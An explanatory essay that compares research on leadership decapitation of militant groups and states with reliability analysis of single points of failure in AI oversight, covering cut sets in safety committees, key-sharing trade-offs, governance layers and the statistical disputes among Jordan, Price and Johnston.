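# Leadership Decapitation Research and Single Points of Failure in AI Oversight

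## What leadership decapitation and single points of failure mean

Leadership decapitation is the killing, capture or forcible removal of the leader or leaders of an organisation or state. Most research on it concerns militant groups. In *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), the US Army officer Bryan Price applies the term to tactics designed to kill or capture a terrorist group's key leaders. In *Leadership Decapitation*, the political scientist Jenna Jordan applies it to the arrest or killing of a group's leadership. Her dataset contains 1,276 cases between 1970 and 2016. States can also lose their leaders by force, as Venezuela and Iran did in 2026.

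Engineers study a related weakness called a single point of failure, which is one component whose loss or takeover is enough to defeat a whole system. Examples are the only pump in a cooling system and the only employee who knows a password. AI oversight consists of the powers to inspect, delay, restrict or stop an AI system, and the people and tools that exercise them. It can have single points of failure too. If only one executive can order a model offline, or only one account can cut its access to other computers, oversight depends on that executive or account.

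### Collapse, decline and new direction

After decapitation, an organisation may collapse, survive but perform worse, or survive under new direction. People who ask whether decapitation works often don't distinguish between these results.

Price's example of collapse is the Solar Temple, a religious movement that ceased to exist after its leader's suicide. Suicide also deprives a group of its leader, though it is not decapitation. The Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo survived its leader's arrest and renamed itself Aleph, but its membership fell by more than 90 percent during the 1990s.

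A change of direction is harder to recognise. In June 2006 a US air strike killed Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the founder of al-Qaeda in Iraq. Craig Whiteside, a scholar of the Islamic State, argues that the killing helped the movement. He took part in the roundtable on Jordan's book that Stephen Tankel introduced in *No Silver Bullets*. A low-profile Iraqi administrator replaced Zarqawi, a controversial foreigner, and the group later standardised how it chose leaders, so that legitimacy came from the position rather than the person. The group now had succession capacity, the ability to pass authority to a new holder by a rule that members have tried and accept. Whiteside credits this practice with helping the movement survive later killings of its leaders.

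Jordan distinguishes weakening, degradation and complete defeat, and says an attack can also strengthen a group by hardening its resolve or winning it sympathy. These outcomes describe the group's strength, but a change of leader can also alter its aims. Colin Clarke, another contributor to Tankel's roundtable, notes that a killing may put a more moderate leader in charge, or may let extreme factions rise and violent splinter groups break away.

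A review of Jordan's book from NDU Press (2023), the publisher of the US National Defense University, treats a decapitation as ineffective if it does not meaningfully diminish the group's operational capacity. That test is sensible for a militant group but would miss a great deal in an AI safety committee, which could keep meeting and issuing approvals at its usual pace after a new chair had turned it into a formality.

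### Loss and takeover

Loss means that a person, key or body stops being available, through death, arrest, dismissal, resignation or failure. Takeover means that the person, key or body keeps working, but under the control of someone who should not have that control. Writers on regulation call this "capture", which is an awkward term here because research on militant groups uses the same word for arresting a leader.

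*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) describes the familiar form of regulatory capture, in which a concentrated industry lobbies officials, hires former regulators and shapes the wording of rules. It also raises a reverse case that proposals for AI governance seldom address. A regulator with great power over AI laboratories could misuse it, for instance by forcing them to cooperate with intelligence services or by retaliating against one that has fallen out of political favour.

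A safeguard against loss can make takeover easier. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes this problem for cryptographic keys. Keeping the key in one well-guarded place is the most secure scheme but highly unreliable, because a computer breakdown, a sudden death or sabotage can make the key inaccessible. Keeping copies in several places solves that problem but increases the danger from break-ins, betrayal and human error.

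Some invented numbers show the size of the trade. Suppose that each copy of a key has a 1 percent chance per year of disappearing and a 1 percent chance of falling into the wrong hands, and that these mishaps strike independently. With one copy, the owner runs a 1 percent risk of each kind. A second copy cuts the chance of losing every copy to 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. It also raises the chance that an intruder obtains at least one copy to 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 percent. Loss has become a hundred times rarer and takeover almost twice as likely. Whether the owner should be pleased depends on which of the two would do more harm. (Shamir's own solution, which splits the key so that any k of n pieces restore it, belongs to a family of approval rules that ease the trade without abolishing it.)

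Tightening security can also create a single point of failure. A company that restricts a powerful account to one trusted officer gives intruders fewer ways in, but it will have a serious problem if that officer resigns.

### Cut sets and path sets in a committee of three

To find out which losses an arrangement can bear, reliability engineers treat each component as either working or failed and ask which combinations keep the whole working. A minimal cut set is a group of components whose joint failure stops the arrangement from working. A minimal path set is a group of components that together can make it work. *Structure Analysis*, a set of lecture slides by Marvin Rausand, defines either kind of group as minimal if it no longer suffices once any one component is taken out. One arrangement can therefore have minimal cut sets of different sizes.

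Take a safety committee with three members, A, B and C, that can order a pause in the use of a model whenever two of the three vote for it. Any two members form a minimal path set, because two votes are enough and one is not. Any two also form a minimal cut set, because once two members are gone the third cannot make a majority. Both lists read {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C}. In Rausand's notation, with 1 for a working member and 0 for a missing one, the state of the committee is

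AB + AC + BC − 2ABC,

which equals 1 when two or three members are working and 0 otherwise. The committee can lose anyone and still act, so no member is a single point of failure.

Now suppose the company changes the rules so that no pause takes effect without the vote of the chair, A. The state of the committee becomes A(B + C − BC). Its minimal path sets are {A, B} and {A, C}, and its minimal cut sets are {A} and {B, C}. The chair is now a single point of failure, although the committee is the same size. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes cut sets with only one entry as frequent weak links, on which engineers concentrate their upgrades.

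The arithmetic was designed for the loss of members, so a member who votes as an outsider instructs still counts as a 1. To look for takeover, a defender has to read the same lists differently. An outsider who controls everyone in a path set can make the committee act, and one who controls everyone in a cut set can block it. Under the amended rules, an outsider who controls the chair can prevent every pause but cannot order one without a second member.

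The lists also depend on what the defender thought to include in the diagram. NASA warns that a cut set of identical components points to a common-cause failure, in which one event disables or compromises several supposedly independent components at once. For example, a single manufacturing defect can make every valve of the same design fail. Similarly, the three committee members may all vote through one login system, or one executive may be able to dismiss all three. Once the diagram includes that executive, the executive alone is a cut set. If the executive can also appoint the replacements and count on their votes, the executive alone is in practice a path set as well.

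A defender must also decide what counts as failure. NASA stresses that a fault tree, the diagram engineers use to derive cut sets, covers only the causes of one chosen undesired event. For the committee, "no pause when the model is dangerous" and "a pause that nobody should have ordered" are separate events and need separate diagrams. If releasing a model instead required the committee's consent, losing two members would block every release, at least until somebody changed the rule.

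### The layers of AI oversight

Writers use the word "oversight" differently. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve "control" for operational measures that prevent failures before or during a system's use, apply "oversight" to governance and review after the fact, and call the two together "supervision". The broad sense of "oversight" covers both, which suits a search for weak points. They also note that oversight meant to prevent harm ultimately requires some control through which to act.

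No one body holds all of these powers. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes scattered, partly overlapping instruments rather than a single end-to-end system.

The innermost layer is the company's own board, together with any safety committee or risk officer. A board can usually replace the chief executive, while a safety committee may decide on a release or only advise. Many developers have published frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they will identify and manage catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0 percent, and they found it unclear who has the final decision or a veto over significant steps such as pausing development. Without knowing who makes a decision, an analyst cannot list its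 cut sets.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed for a stock market listing in October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the proposed structure gives the seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters through one special share, while a separate trust elects most of the board. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left. On that reading, departures would shift power from the founders to the trust without any change to the rules.

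Government bodies, the second layer, make rules, receive reports, test models and impose fines. Stelling and colleagues describe two legal regimes that rely on the companies' frameworks. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

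These bodies can change direction as well as disappear. The US government turned its AI safety institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has a different remit. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* treats the change as a sign that a government's goals may diverge from those of safety. It is harder to say whether this was a takeover. The office survived under new direction, as it would after a takeover, but an elected government has a fair claim to redirect its own agency.

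Outside auditors and evaluators examine a model or a company's conduct. They can find and report problems, but it normally takes a board, a regulator or a court to stop anything. They also need the company's permission to do their work unless a law or contract guarantees access. Manheim and Homewood add that auditing logs for past errors helps only if the audit procedure can identify what happened.

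Technical access controls determine who can reach, change or copy a system. They rely on credentials, which are the passwords, cryptographic keys and account permissions that grant this access. They also protect an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so a company that loses sole possession of them can no longer switch off every copy.

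Shutdown powers depend on all the other layers. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) counts both technical safeguards and the institutional authority to compel changes among the requirements for correcting or shutting down AI systems. An official with authority but no working mechanism cannot stop a model, and neither can an engineer who has the mechanism but will not use it without an order, so the authority and the mechanism each need a backup. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) identifies a further weakness in automatic switches, which is that somebody must anticipate and specify the events that trigger them. That is difficult for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, often faster than a person can follow.

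The number of layers is therefore a poor guide to safety. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* lists redundancy, institutional diversity and resistance to single points of failure as the working requirements of a resilient institution, but two layers back each other up only if they can do the same job. An auditor's report, for example, cannot replace a missing shutdown credential. A filled post is also not always a working component, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) cautions that the mere presence of overseers can create an illusion of control.

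### How far the comparison reaches

Nearly everything researchers know about leadership decapitation comes from studying organisations that somebody wanted to destroy. AI oversight is something to preserve, and the two cases differ in more than whether the aim is to attack or defend.

Price argues that decapitation can work only where leaders matter to an organisation's success and are hard to replace. He thinks terrorist groups meet both conditions because they are violent, clandestine and based on values. Their leaders seldom answer to a board or a superior. They avoid writing down how the group operates, because documents help the state destroy it, and they fear their own deputies. Abimael Guzmán, who led the Shining Path in Peru, prepared none of his lieutenants to command in his absence. Drug cartels are also violent and clandestine, but in Price's account the money attracts a steady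 supply of successors. He criticises scholars who treat leadership succession as the same in every kind of organisation.

By that reasoning, AI oversight should suffer less from the loss of a leader, because companies and agencies have boards, legal duties and written procedures, and can advertise a vacancy. But a safety team that relies on one founder's judgement and reputation may be more like a values-based group than it looks on an organisation chart.

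Other differences make the findings harder to apply to AI oversight. Studies of militants mostly measure whether the whole organisation survives, whereas oversight is often one function inside a company that can prosper without it. Oversight leaders are also far more likely to leave through resignation, dismissal or reorganisation than through violence. Megan Stewart, in Tankel's roundtable, observes that governments probably do not choose their targets at random. Groups that expect attacks have reason to prepare for them, so some of the resilience researchers observe may come from practice, which an oversight body that has never lost its leader lacks.

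The findings on leadership decapitation serve as hypotheses to test in AI oversight. Jordan, for instance, argues that groups with clear rules and a division of responsibilities are more likely to withstand the sudden removal of a leader. If the same is true of AI oversight, a safety committee with written procedures and trained deputies should survive the loss of its chair better than one that runs on personal authority. Testing this would require evidence from companies and agencies. That evidence would still not address the risk of a bad replacement, because procedures that help any successor take over smoothly would also help the wrong one.

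## How to test whether losing a leader changed what followed

Nobody can observe what would have happened to an organisation if it had kept the leader it lost. The simplest substitute is the organisation's own past. A researcher counts its attacks in the year before the leader's death and in the year after, and attributes the difference to the death. This is sound only if nothing else was about to change, but governments often go after leaders when other changes are about to happen.

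Johnston, in *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012), notes that militant leaders tend to be killed or captured at key junctures, when the government may already be more likely to win or to lose. A government that sees an insurgency growing has a reason to strike at its leadership. If the violence then keeps rising, as it would have anyway, the strike seems to have backfired. Jones and Olken (2007), in *Hit or Miss?*, found a similar pattern for national leaders, with war more than doubling the yearly chance of an assassination attempt.

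Governments also rarely rely on one measure at a time. In the roundtable *Leadership Targeting* (Tankel, Whiteside and colleagues, 2021), Whiteside points out that the United States has always combined targeting leaders with other measures, including freezing assets and fighting large counterinsurgency campaigns. Any of these might explain why a group declined.

### How selection bias can reverse the answer

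Comparing groups that lost a leader with groups that did not brings a different problem, selection bias, which arises when the two sets of groups differed from the start. Suppose that strong groups collapse 10 percent of the time and weak ones 50 percent, and that removing the leader adds 10 percentage points to either figure. Governments aim mostly at strong groups. These invented numbers give the following results for every 100 groups:

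| | Strong groups | Weak groups | Total collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader removed | 80, of which 16 collapse | 20, of which 12 collapse | 28 |
| Never targeted | 20, of which 2 collapse | 80, of which 40 collapse | 42 |
| Attempt failed | 80, of which 8 collapse | 20, of which 10 collapse | 18 |

Losing a leader made every group more likely to collapse, but comparing the first two rows makes it look protective. Groups whose leaders survived an attempt are a better comparison because they have the same mix of strong and weak groups as those that lost a leader. Subtracting their collapse rate of 18 percent from the 28 percent for groups that lost a leader gives the true effect of 10 percentage points.

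The bias can also make decapitation look more effective than it is. Suppose governments mostly reach the leaders of weak groups, perhaps because a disintegrating group has more informers. If 80 of the 100 targeted groups are weak and 80 of the 100 untargeted groups are strong, 52 percent of the targeted groups collapse, compared with 18 percent of the untargeted ones. The apparent effect is 34 points, while the true effect is 10.

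Anyone studying AI oversight will have the same problem. If a head of safety resigns because the company has stopped listening, oversight is already weakening, so further weakening after the resignation does not show that the resignation caused it.

### Comparing successful and failed attempts

Jones and Olken collected 298 publicly reported attempts on the lives of national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. They left out coups, in which the attackers wanted power for themselves, and plots that never led to an attempt. Their main comparison uses the 251 cases in which the attacker used the weapon. They argue that, at that point, whether the leader dies depends largely on chance. For example, in 1939 Adolf Hitler left a Munich beer hall shortly before a bomb would probably have killed him, because bad weather had ruled out flying and he had to catch a train.

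Their basic equation is

y = β × SUCCESS + γX + ε.

The outcome, y, might be a move from autocracy to democracy. SUCCESS is 1 if the leader died and 0 if the leader survived, X stands for other measured characteristics, and ε stands for everything unmeasured. If SUCCESS is unrelated to ε, β is the average difference in y between attempts that killed the leader and attempts that the leader survived.

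No test can confirm that assumption directly, so Jones and Olken checked whether countries with successful and failed attempts had looked alike the year before. They compared eight characteristics, including democracy, war, and the leader's age and time in office. Only population differed by more than chance would easily explain, which is unsurprising when comparing eight characteristics. Together, the eight did not predict success, although a finer democracy score, used in place of the yes-or-no measure, did help to predict it in some versions of the test. Jones and Olken also allowed for the type of weapon and the number of attempts in a year, since both affect the odds that a leader dies. When they limited the failed attempts to the 40 that wounded the leader, most estimates changed little but became less certain.

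Johnston applied the design to insurgencies. He found 118 attempts to kill or capture top leaders in 90 campaigns between 1975 and 2003, and 46 of the attempts succeeded. Successful and failed attempts again looked similar in the regime, income and military personnel of the country fighting the insurgency, and in the elevation and remoteness of the conflict area. They differed in the country's population. None of these characteristics measures how the fighting was going, so the comparison would not detect cases where an attempt succeeded because the insurgency was already collapsing and could no longer protect its leader.

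The design also depends on finding the failed attempts, which governments may prefer to hide. Johnston replies that insurgents have every reason to publicise them. He adds that missing failures would distort the result only if they clustered around turning points in a war, when press coverage is usually heaviest. This is plausible but hard to verify. Jones and Olken found 263 reported attempts in the *New York Times*, another 33 in the *Washington Post* and only 2 more in the *Wall Street Journal*, so a fourth newspaper would probably have added few.

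The probability of a hit may also change over time, and Rigterink (2020), in *The Wane of Command*, found a strong trend for drone strikes on terrorist leaders in Pakistan. If violence was also changing over those years, a simple comparison of hits and misses partly compares late years with early ones. Rigterink therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which takes the change in a group's attacks from before a hit to after it and subtracts the corresponding change around a miss. The analysis also allows for lasting differences between groups and for trends that affect all of them. Rigterink argues that earlier studies of this type, including Johnston's, lacked the data to do this properly, though Johnston did allow for differences between decades.

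Jones and Olken warn that comparing hits with misses cannot by itself separate the effect of success from the effect of failure, even with better data. In the invented example, 28 percent of groups collapsed after a removal and 18 percent after a failed attempt. That gap could mean that removal made collapse 10 points more likely and failure had no effect. It could also mean that removal had no effect and a failed attempt made groups 10 points less likely to collapse, for instance because they tightened their security. Similarly, an autocrat who survives an attempt may crack down on the opposition.

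To separate the effects of successful and failed assassination attempts, Jones and Olken compared years with an attempt to years without one. They used a country's characteristics to estimate how likely an attempt was, and matched years in which that likelihood was similar. The results of this method, called propensity-score matching, suggested that successful assassinations caused most of the differences. Jones and Olken call this analysis more speculative because attempts do not happen at random and matching accounts only for factors they could measure. The distinction still matters for policy because about three-quarters of attempts fail, so even a small opposite effect of failure can cancel much of the average effect of an attempt.

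### The dispute over comparison cases

Johnston's main criticism of earlier security research was that it covered only cases in which a government had killed or captured the leader. Researchers can use such cases to count how often groups collapsed afterwards, but they can't tell from them how many would have collapsed anyway.

Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, credits Johnston with including failed attempts but does not think they settle whether decapitation is a good strategy. She argues that researchers must also follow groups that never lost a leader. A group whose leader survived one attempt may have lost a leader in another, so it is not necessarily an unaffected comparison case. Failed strikes can also kill civilians and give people a motive for revenge, or teach a group to adapt. She adds that the imbalance in population might explain part of the result.

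Both are partly right, because they address different questions. Failed attempts are the better comparison for estimating the effect of removing a leader once an attempt is under way. They can't show whether a government should have made the attempt, because the baseline then includes the harm done by failed attempts. Comparing with groups that nobody targeted keeps that harm out of the baseline, but it brings back the selection bias that failed attempts were meant to avoid.

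Johnston partly answered the objection in his original article. He used matching to compare years with and without attempts, and found that failed attempts had a small effect that he could not distinguish from zero. This is some evidence against a large backlash, at least in how campaigns ended, but it doesn't rule out the slower harms that Jordan describes.

### Measuring how long groups last

Price avoided the search for failed attempts by using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to compare how long patients live under different treatments. He followed 207 terrorist groups from their first attack to their last, or to 2008 if they were still active. The quantity he estimated is the hazard, the rate at which groups that have survived so far come to an end. In the Cox model that he used, the hazard of a group at time t is

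h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …).

All groups share the baseline hazard h₀(t). Each x is a characteristic, such as having allies or having lost a leader, and exp(β) is its hazard ratio. If 4 in every 100 surviving groups would normally end within a year, a hazard ratio of 3 raises that to about 12.

The method can use unfinished histories. A group still active in 2008 counts as having lasted at least that long, so the researcher need not discard it or guess when it will end. The variable for losing a leader switches on only when the loss occurs, because a group must survive for a while before it can lose its leader. Simply comparing the lifespans of groups that ever lost a leader with those of groups that never did would attribute the years before the loss to the loss itself.

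Survival analysis can still suffer from selection bias. The comparison is fair only if the groups that lost a leader would otherwise have lasted as long as similar groups that kept theirs. Price controlled for each group's size, ideology, allies and rivals, and for the wealth and regime of the state fighting it. In the invented example, controlling for a good measure of strength would be enough, because removal adds 10 points among both the strong groups and the weak ones. In Price's study, any difference in strength that his variables missed could still bias the results.

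He tried to check for selection bias by looking at leaders who died of illness or in accidents. If decapitation only looked harmful because badly run groups leave their leaders exposed, these deaths should not make groups more likely to end. When he assumed that the effect of a death lasts indefinitely, groups whose leaders died this way were 2.5 times as likely to end, though the result fell just short of statistical significance. The check rests on very few deaths, and no group ended in the same year that its leader died this way. It suggests that losing a leader can damage a group, but it doesn't measure how much selection bias remains in the estimate for killings and arrests.

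The Cox model also assumes that a hazard ratio stays the same over time. Price tested this assumption and found that it didn't hold for decapitation, so he let the ratio shrink using the formula exp(2.17 − 0.073t). This gives a ratio of about 8.8 at the start, 8.1 after one year and 4.2 after ten. He concludes that decapitation may have no effect after roughly twenty years, although the formula still gives a ratio of about 2 at that point. He describes the decline both as older groups coping better with a loss and as the effect fading after each loss. These are different claims, and a defender would want to know which is right.

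His rules for including groups in the dataset could bias the result the other way. Most groups had to have carried out at least four attacks, one of them fatal. A group that fell apart after losing its leader early might never have qualified.

### Jordan's two-year window

In a 2009 study, Jordan used a stricter test, counting a decapitation as a success only if the group was then inactive for two years, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*. A fixed window is easy to understand and limits the number of other events that could explain a group's end, but using one means assuming that any effect worth counting will appear within it.

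Price objects that two years is an arbitrary limit. He argues that researchers shouldn't judge decapitation by whether it ends terrorism quickly, since almost nobody in the field believes that any one measure can do that alone. He compares judging it that way to rejecting chemotherapy because of its short-term side effects. In his data, 40 of the 131 groups that lost a leader ended within two years, but about 70 percent had ended by 2008.

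Jordan replies that Price should look at how long the remaining groups took to end. If a group ends ten years after losing its leader, something else may well have caused it. This is a good objection to the 70 percent figure, which counts every later ending, whatever its cause. It is less effective against Price's survival models, in which he also limited the effect to two years and to one. Groups that lost a leader had a higher hazard of ending each time, so the length of the window cannot by itself explain why he and Jordan disagree.

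Part of the disagreement comes from what each study compares. If 30 percent of groups end within two years of losing a leader, decapitation usually fails to destroy a group quickly, but it may still have made the ending much more likely if only 10 percent of similar groups would have ended otherwise. Johnston's complaint about missing comparison cases doesn't fully apply to Jordan here, because she compared groups that lost leaders with groups that kept them. In *Can Al-Qa`ida Survive Bin Ladin's Death?*, she reports that groups whose leaders had been killed or arrested declined at a lower rate. But the invented example produced the same pattern, 28 percent against 42, even though removal harmed every group. Without knowing how strong Jordan's groups were beforehand, a reader cannot tell how much of her finding comes from selection.

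The researchers also counted different people as leaders. Price and Johnston included only those at the top, while Jordan argues that leaving out the next ranks may make decapitation look more effective than it is. Johnston studied insurgencies, some of which do not target civilians, so his cases only partly overlap with Jordan's. He criticises researchers who count only quick and decisive defeats, but his own measure of whether a campaign ended covers only the year of the attempt to remove the leader.

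### Choosing an outcome

Even with a perfect comparison, researchers can reach opposite conclusions if they measure different outcomes. Suppose a group carries out 10 attacks in the year before its leader's death, killing 5 people in each, and 16 in the year after, killing 2 in each. Attacks have risen by 60 percent, but deaths have fallen from 50 to 32. A study of whether the group collapsed would record no success, because the group still exists. Johnston cites a similar observation by the terrorism scholar Daniel Byman, who found that attacks by the Palestinian group Hamas became more frequent but less deadly as Israel carried out targeted killings.

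The same problem makes published results hard to compare. Rigterink found more attacks after a hit than after a miss, while Price found that groups losing a leader were more likely to end. Both can be right, because a group that is losing control of its members may become more violent before it breaks up. Rigterink suggests that new leaders struggle to control members who want more violence than the leaders do.

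The length of the period studied matters too. Hepworth (2014), in *Terrorist retaliation*, found no change in the frequency of attacks in the two months after the killing of senior al-Qaeda leaders. Rigterink found an increase that was statistically significant in three of the six months after a hit. Political Science Now's *Drone Strikes Targeting Terrorist Leaders Could Increase Terrorism* notes that this study covers only about a year after a strike and does not capture how the general threat of drones affects groups. A before-and-after count of attacks would also miss damage to training, planning or communication. *Were Drone Strikes Effective?* (2022) used captured al-Qaeda documents to look for such damage and found it, but mostly late in the American campaign in Pakistan.

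States seldom disappear when their leaders die, so Jones and Olken measured changes in institutions and war instead. Their measure of institutions relied on experts who rate countries as democratic or autocratic, and those experts might infer a change of system just because the leader had changed. Jones and Olken therefore added a second measure from a separate source, the share of later leaders who took and left office by lawful means. Both measures gave results in the same direction.

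Researchers studying AI oversight would need a similar safeguard. After a new safety chief arrives, staff may describe the company as more or less cautious because of what they think of the newcomer. Researchers could check those impressions against records of how many releases the company delayed and why.

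## Militant groups and drug cartels after losing their leaders

Jordan, Price and Johnston produced most of the commonly quoted figures on decapitation and militant groups. Jordan concludes that decapitation rarely works. Price finds that it has a large effect on how long terrorist groups last, and Johnston finds a large effect on how counterinsurgency campaigns end.

Jordan published the first of these studies in 2009. It covered 298 cases in which a group lost a leader, across 96 groups according to The Wilson Quarterly (2010). The Dish's *Cutting The Head Off The Snake* (2011) reports that 53 percent of the groups that lost a leader fell apart, compared with 70 percent of those that kept their leaders. Jordan inferred that decapitation often prolongs a group's life.

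| Study | Cases | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan, 2009 article | 298 losses of a leader in 96 groups | 1945–2004 | Groups that lost a leader collapsed less often than the others |
| Price | 207 groups, with 204 killings or captures | 1970–2008 | Groups that lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end |
| Johnston | 118 attempts in 90 campaigns, 46 successful | 1975–2003 | Governments won more often in years when an attempt succeeded |
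| Jordan, 2019 book | 1,276 cases in about 180 groups | 1970–2016 | Decapitation was largely ineffective, especially against large and religious groups |

In Price's data, 71 percent of the groups that lost a leader had ended by 2008 (93 of 131), compared with 58 percent of those that did not (44 of 76). In Jordan's data, groups that lost a leader ended less often than groups that did not. Because these are raw counts, with no statistical model applied, the disagreement must come partly from which groups and leaders each researcher counted. Price left out most groups with fewer than four attacks. Groups that small tend to vanish before a government removes a leader, so a dataset that includes them will show more collapses among groups that never lost one.

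Price's ratios of 3.6 to 6.7 depend on how long he assumes the effect of losing a leader lasts. They are much larger than the gap between 71 and 58 percent because they compare yearly risks rather than final totals.

### What Johnston's percentages mean

Johnston compared years in which a government removed an insurgent leader with years in which it tried and failed. Removal raised the chance that the campaign ended that year by 27 percentage points, and the chance that the government won by 32 points. The margin of error puts the second figure between about 18 and 46 points.

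These figures are increases in percentage points. In an average year, about 5 percent of the campaigns in Johnston's data ended in a government victory. An increase of 32 percentage points would raise that to 37 percent, while a 32 percent increase would raise it to less than 7 percent. Johnston's Belfer Center policy brief, *The Effectiveness of Leadership Decapitation in Combating Insurgencies*, describes states as "almost 33 percent more likely" to win, which sounds like the smaller effect, but the regressions in his article support the larger one.

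Removing a leader had a bigger effect on victories than on endings as a whole, but the difference of 5 points is well within the margin of error. Because victory is only one way for a campaign to end, a real difference would mean that some campaigns that would have ended in a settlement or a defeat ended in victory instead.

His results on violence are less stable. In the simplest version of the model, insurgents carried out about 24 percent more attacks after a removal than after a failed attempt, but chance could easily produce that difference. (Johnston's text describes this estimate as negative, but his table shows a positive number.) Removals were associated with about half as many attacks once he accounted for the region and the method of attack, and with 81 percent fewer once he also accounted for the previous year's attacks. His estimates of how campaigns end barely changed when he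 made similar adjustments, so they deserve more confidence. Deaths also fell after removals in most versions of the model, but his count combines civilians, soldiers and insurgents, so it does not show who became safer.

### Age and size

Price's best-known result is that losing a leader in its first year makes a group more than eight times as likely to end, with the effect halving after ten years and perhaps vanishing by twenty. Those ratios mean little without knowing how likely a group was to end anyway. Price estimates that groups last 16.2 years on average, which corresponds to a hazard of roughly 6 percent a year. As an illustration, assume that every group faces that hazard whatever its age. Its chance of ending within a year is then

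1 − exp(−0.06 × hazard ratio).

A ratio of 8 gives a group a 38 percent chance of ending in the year after it loses its leader, so even a very young group would be more likely than not to survive that year. A ratio of 4 gives a 21 percent chance, and the ratio of about 2 that Price's formula gives at twenty years means an 11 percent chance. A ratio of 1, meaning no effect, gives 6 percent.

Jordan also found that older groups withstand decapitation better, and in her review of both articles she notes that she and Price agree on a threshold of about twenty years. Johnston, by contrast, found that removing a leader raised the chance of victory by 28 percentage points in campaigns of up to ten years and by 46 points in longer ones. He suggests that the loss can break the morale of fighters worn down by a long war. Jordan objects that his ten-year cutoff groups an eleven-year-old insurgency with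 much older ones. The result for long campaigns also rests on only 27 observations.

Price found no significant difference between how large and small groups fared after losing a leader, while Jordan found large ones more resilient. Price's counts slightly support Jordan's finding. Of the groups that lost a leader, 36 of the 37 with fewer than 100 members had ended by 2008, compared with 14 of the 25 with 1,000 to 10,000 members. Part of that gap exists because small groups end more often even when they keep their leaders. Only six groups with more than 10,000 members lost a leader in his data, too few to show much about the largest organisations.

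### The dispute over religious groups

Price reports that religious groups are easier to destroy than nationalist ones after decapitation. Jordan reports that religious and separatist groups are the hardest to destroy. Both cannot be right if they mean the same thing, but Price's table suggests that they do not:

| | Ended after losing a leader | Ended without losing a leader |
|---|---|---|
| Religious groups | 17 of 36 (47 percent) | 4 of 17 (24 percent) |
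| Nationalist groups | 23 of 36 (64 percent) | 23 of 38 (61 percent) |

Religious groups that lost a leader ended less often than nationalist groups that did, which fits Jordan's claim. But losing a leader doubled the religious groups' rate of ending and hardly changed the nationalist groups' rate, which fits Price's claim. Which type of group ranks as more resilient depends on whether "resilient" means likely to survive a loss or little changed by one.

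Price's statistical model is harder to interpret. He reports that religious groups are ordinarily about 77 percent less likely to end than nationalist groups, but almost five times more likely to end when they lose a leader. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the table. One plausible explanation is that "five" is an interaction term, which here would show how much more a loss multiplies the risk for religious groups than for nationalist ones. If so, it has to be multiplied by religious groups' lower starting risk, which is 0.23 times that of nationalist groups. The result is about 1.15, which would make the two kinds of group about equally likely to end after losing a leader.

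Jordan and Price also measured different outcomes. In her book, Jordan found Islamist groups 2.87 times as likely as other groups to resume attacks within a year of losing a leader. Price recorded whether a group ever ended, so a group that attacks again after six months and dissolves after six years would support both of their findings.

Differences between Jordan's and Price's samples probably widen the gap between their findings. Jordan counts each loss of a leader as a separate case, including leaders below the top, and her book describes 81 attempts to target the leaders of Hamas alone. A group that survives can supply dozens of cases, while a group that collapses after its first loss can supply only one. Unless the analysis corrects for this, a few durable groups will make decapitation look less effective, and many of the most heavily targeted groups since 2001 have been Islamist. Price's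 data end in 2008 and include only top leaders. He also put each group in a single category, although he acknowledges that Hamas is both nationalist and Islamist.

Johnston found no significant difference between Islamist insurgencies and others, but his data can't settle the disagreement because they include only ten removals of Islamist leaders, all before the campaigns that followed the September 2001 attacks.

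### Bureaucracy, popular support and ideology

Age, size and religion may matter mainly because they are associated with other traits. In *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark*, Jordan (2014) proposed that a group's resilience depends on its bureaucracy and on support from the surrounding community. Older and larger groups tend to become bureaucratic, which makes succession clearer. Popular support brings in money, recruits and information. In her book, she added ideology as a third source of resilience. When a group's beliefs come from a religious or national community, followers do not need a particular leader to keep explaining them.

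Price's theory implies the opposite. Besides the effects of secrecy, he stresses that terrorist groups depend on charismatic leaders because they have no legal authority. Jordan replies that Price never defines charisma, and that if all terrorist groups share these weaknesses, the theory cannot explain why many survive. She also cites documents showing that al-Qaeda in Iraq and its successor kept bureaucratic records despite the danger. Her objection to Price's explanation is strong, but it does not refute his statistical result.

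Researchers disagree about how much the 1992 capture of Abimael Guzmán, the leader of Peru's Shining Path, damaged the group. Johnston writes that it crippled the group's bid for power. Jordan argues that the group withstood the loss because it still had an organised hierarchy and considerable public support. By the time police arrested Guzmán's successor, Óscar Ramírez Durand, in 1999, the group had already lost many members and much of its structure, and Jordan argues that this decay made the second loss damaging. But the first loss may have helped cause the decay, and a single case is not enough to separate these explanations.

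The Islamic State offers clearer evidence that rules can help a group survive. In the roundtable on Jordan's book, Whiteside describes the qualifications the movement set for its leader, including descent from the Prophet Muhammad's tribe, religious credentials and earlier service. It avoided charismatic candidates. After a US raid killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in 2019, the group announced a new caliph without revealing his real name.

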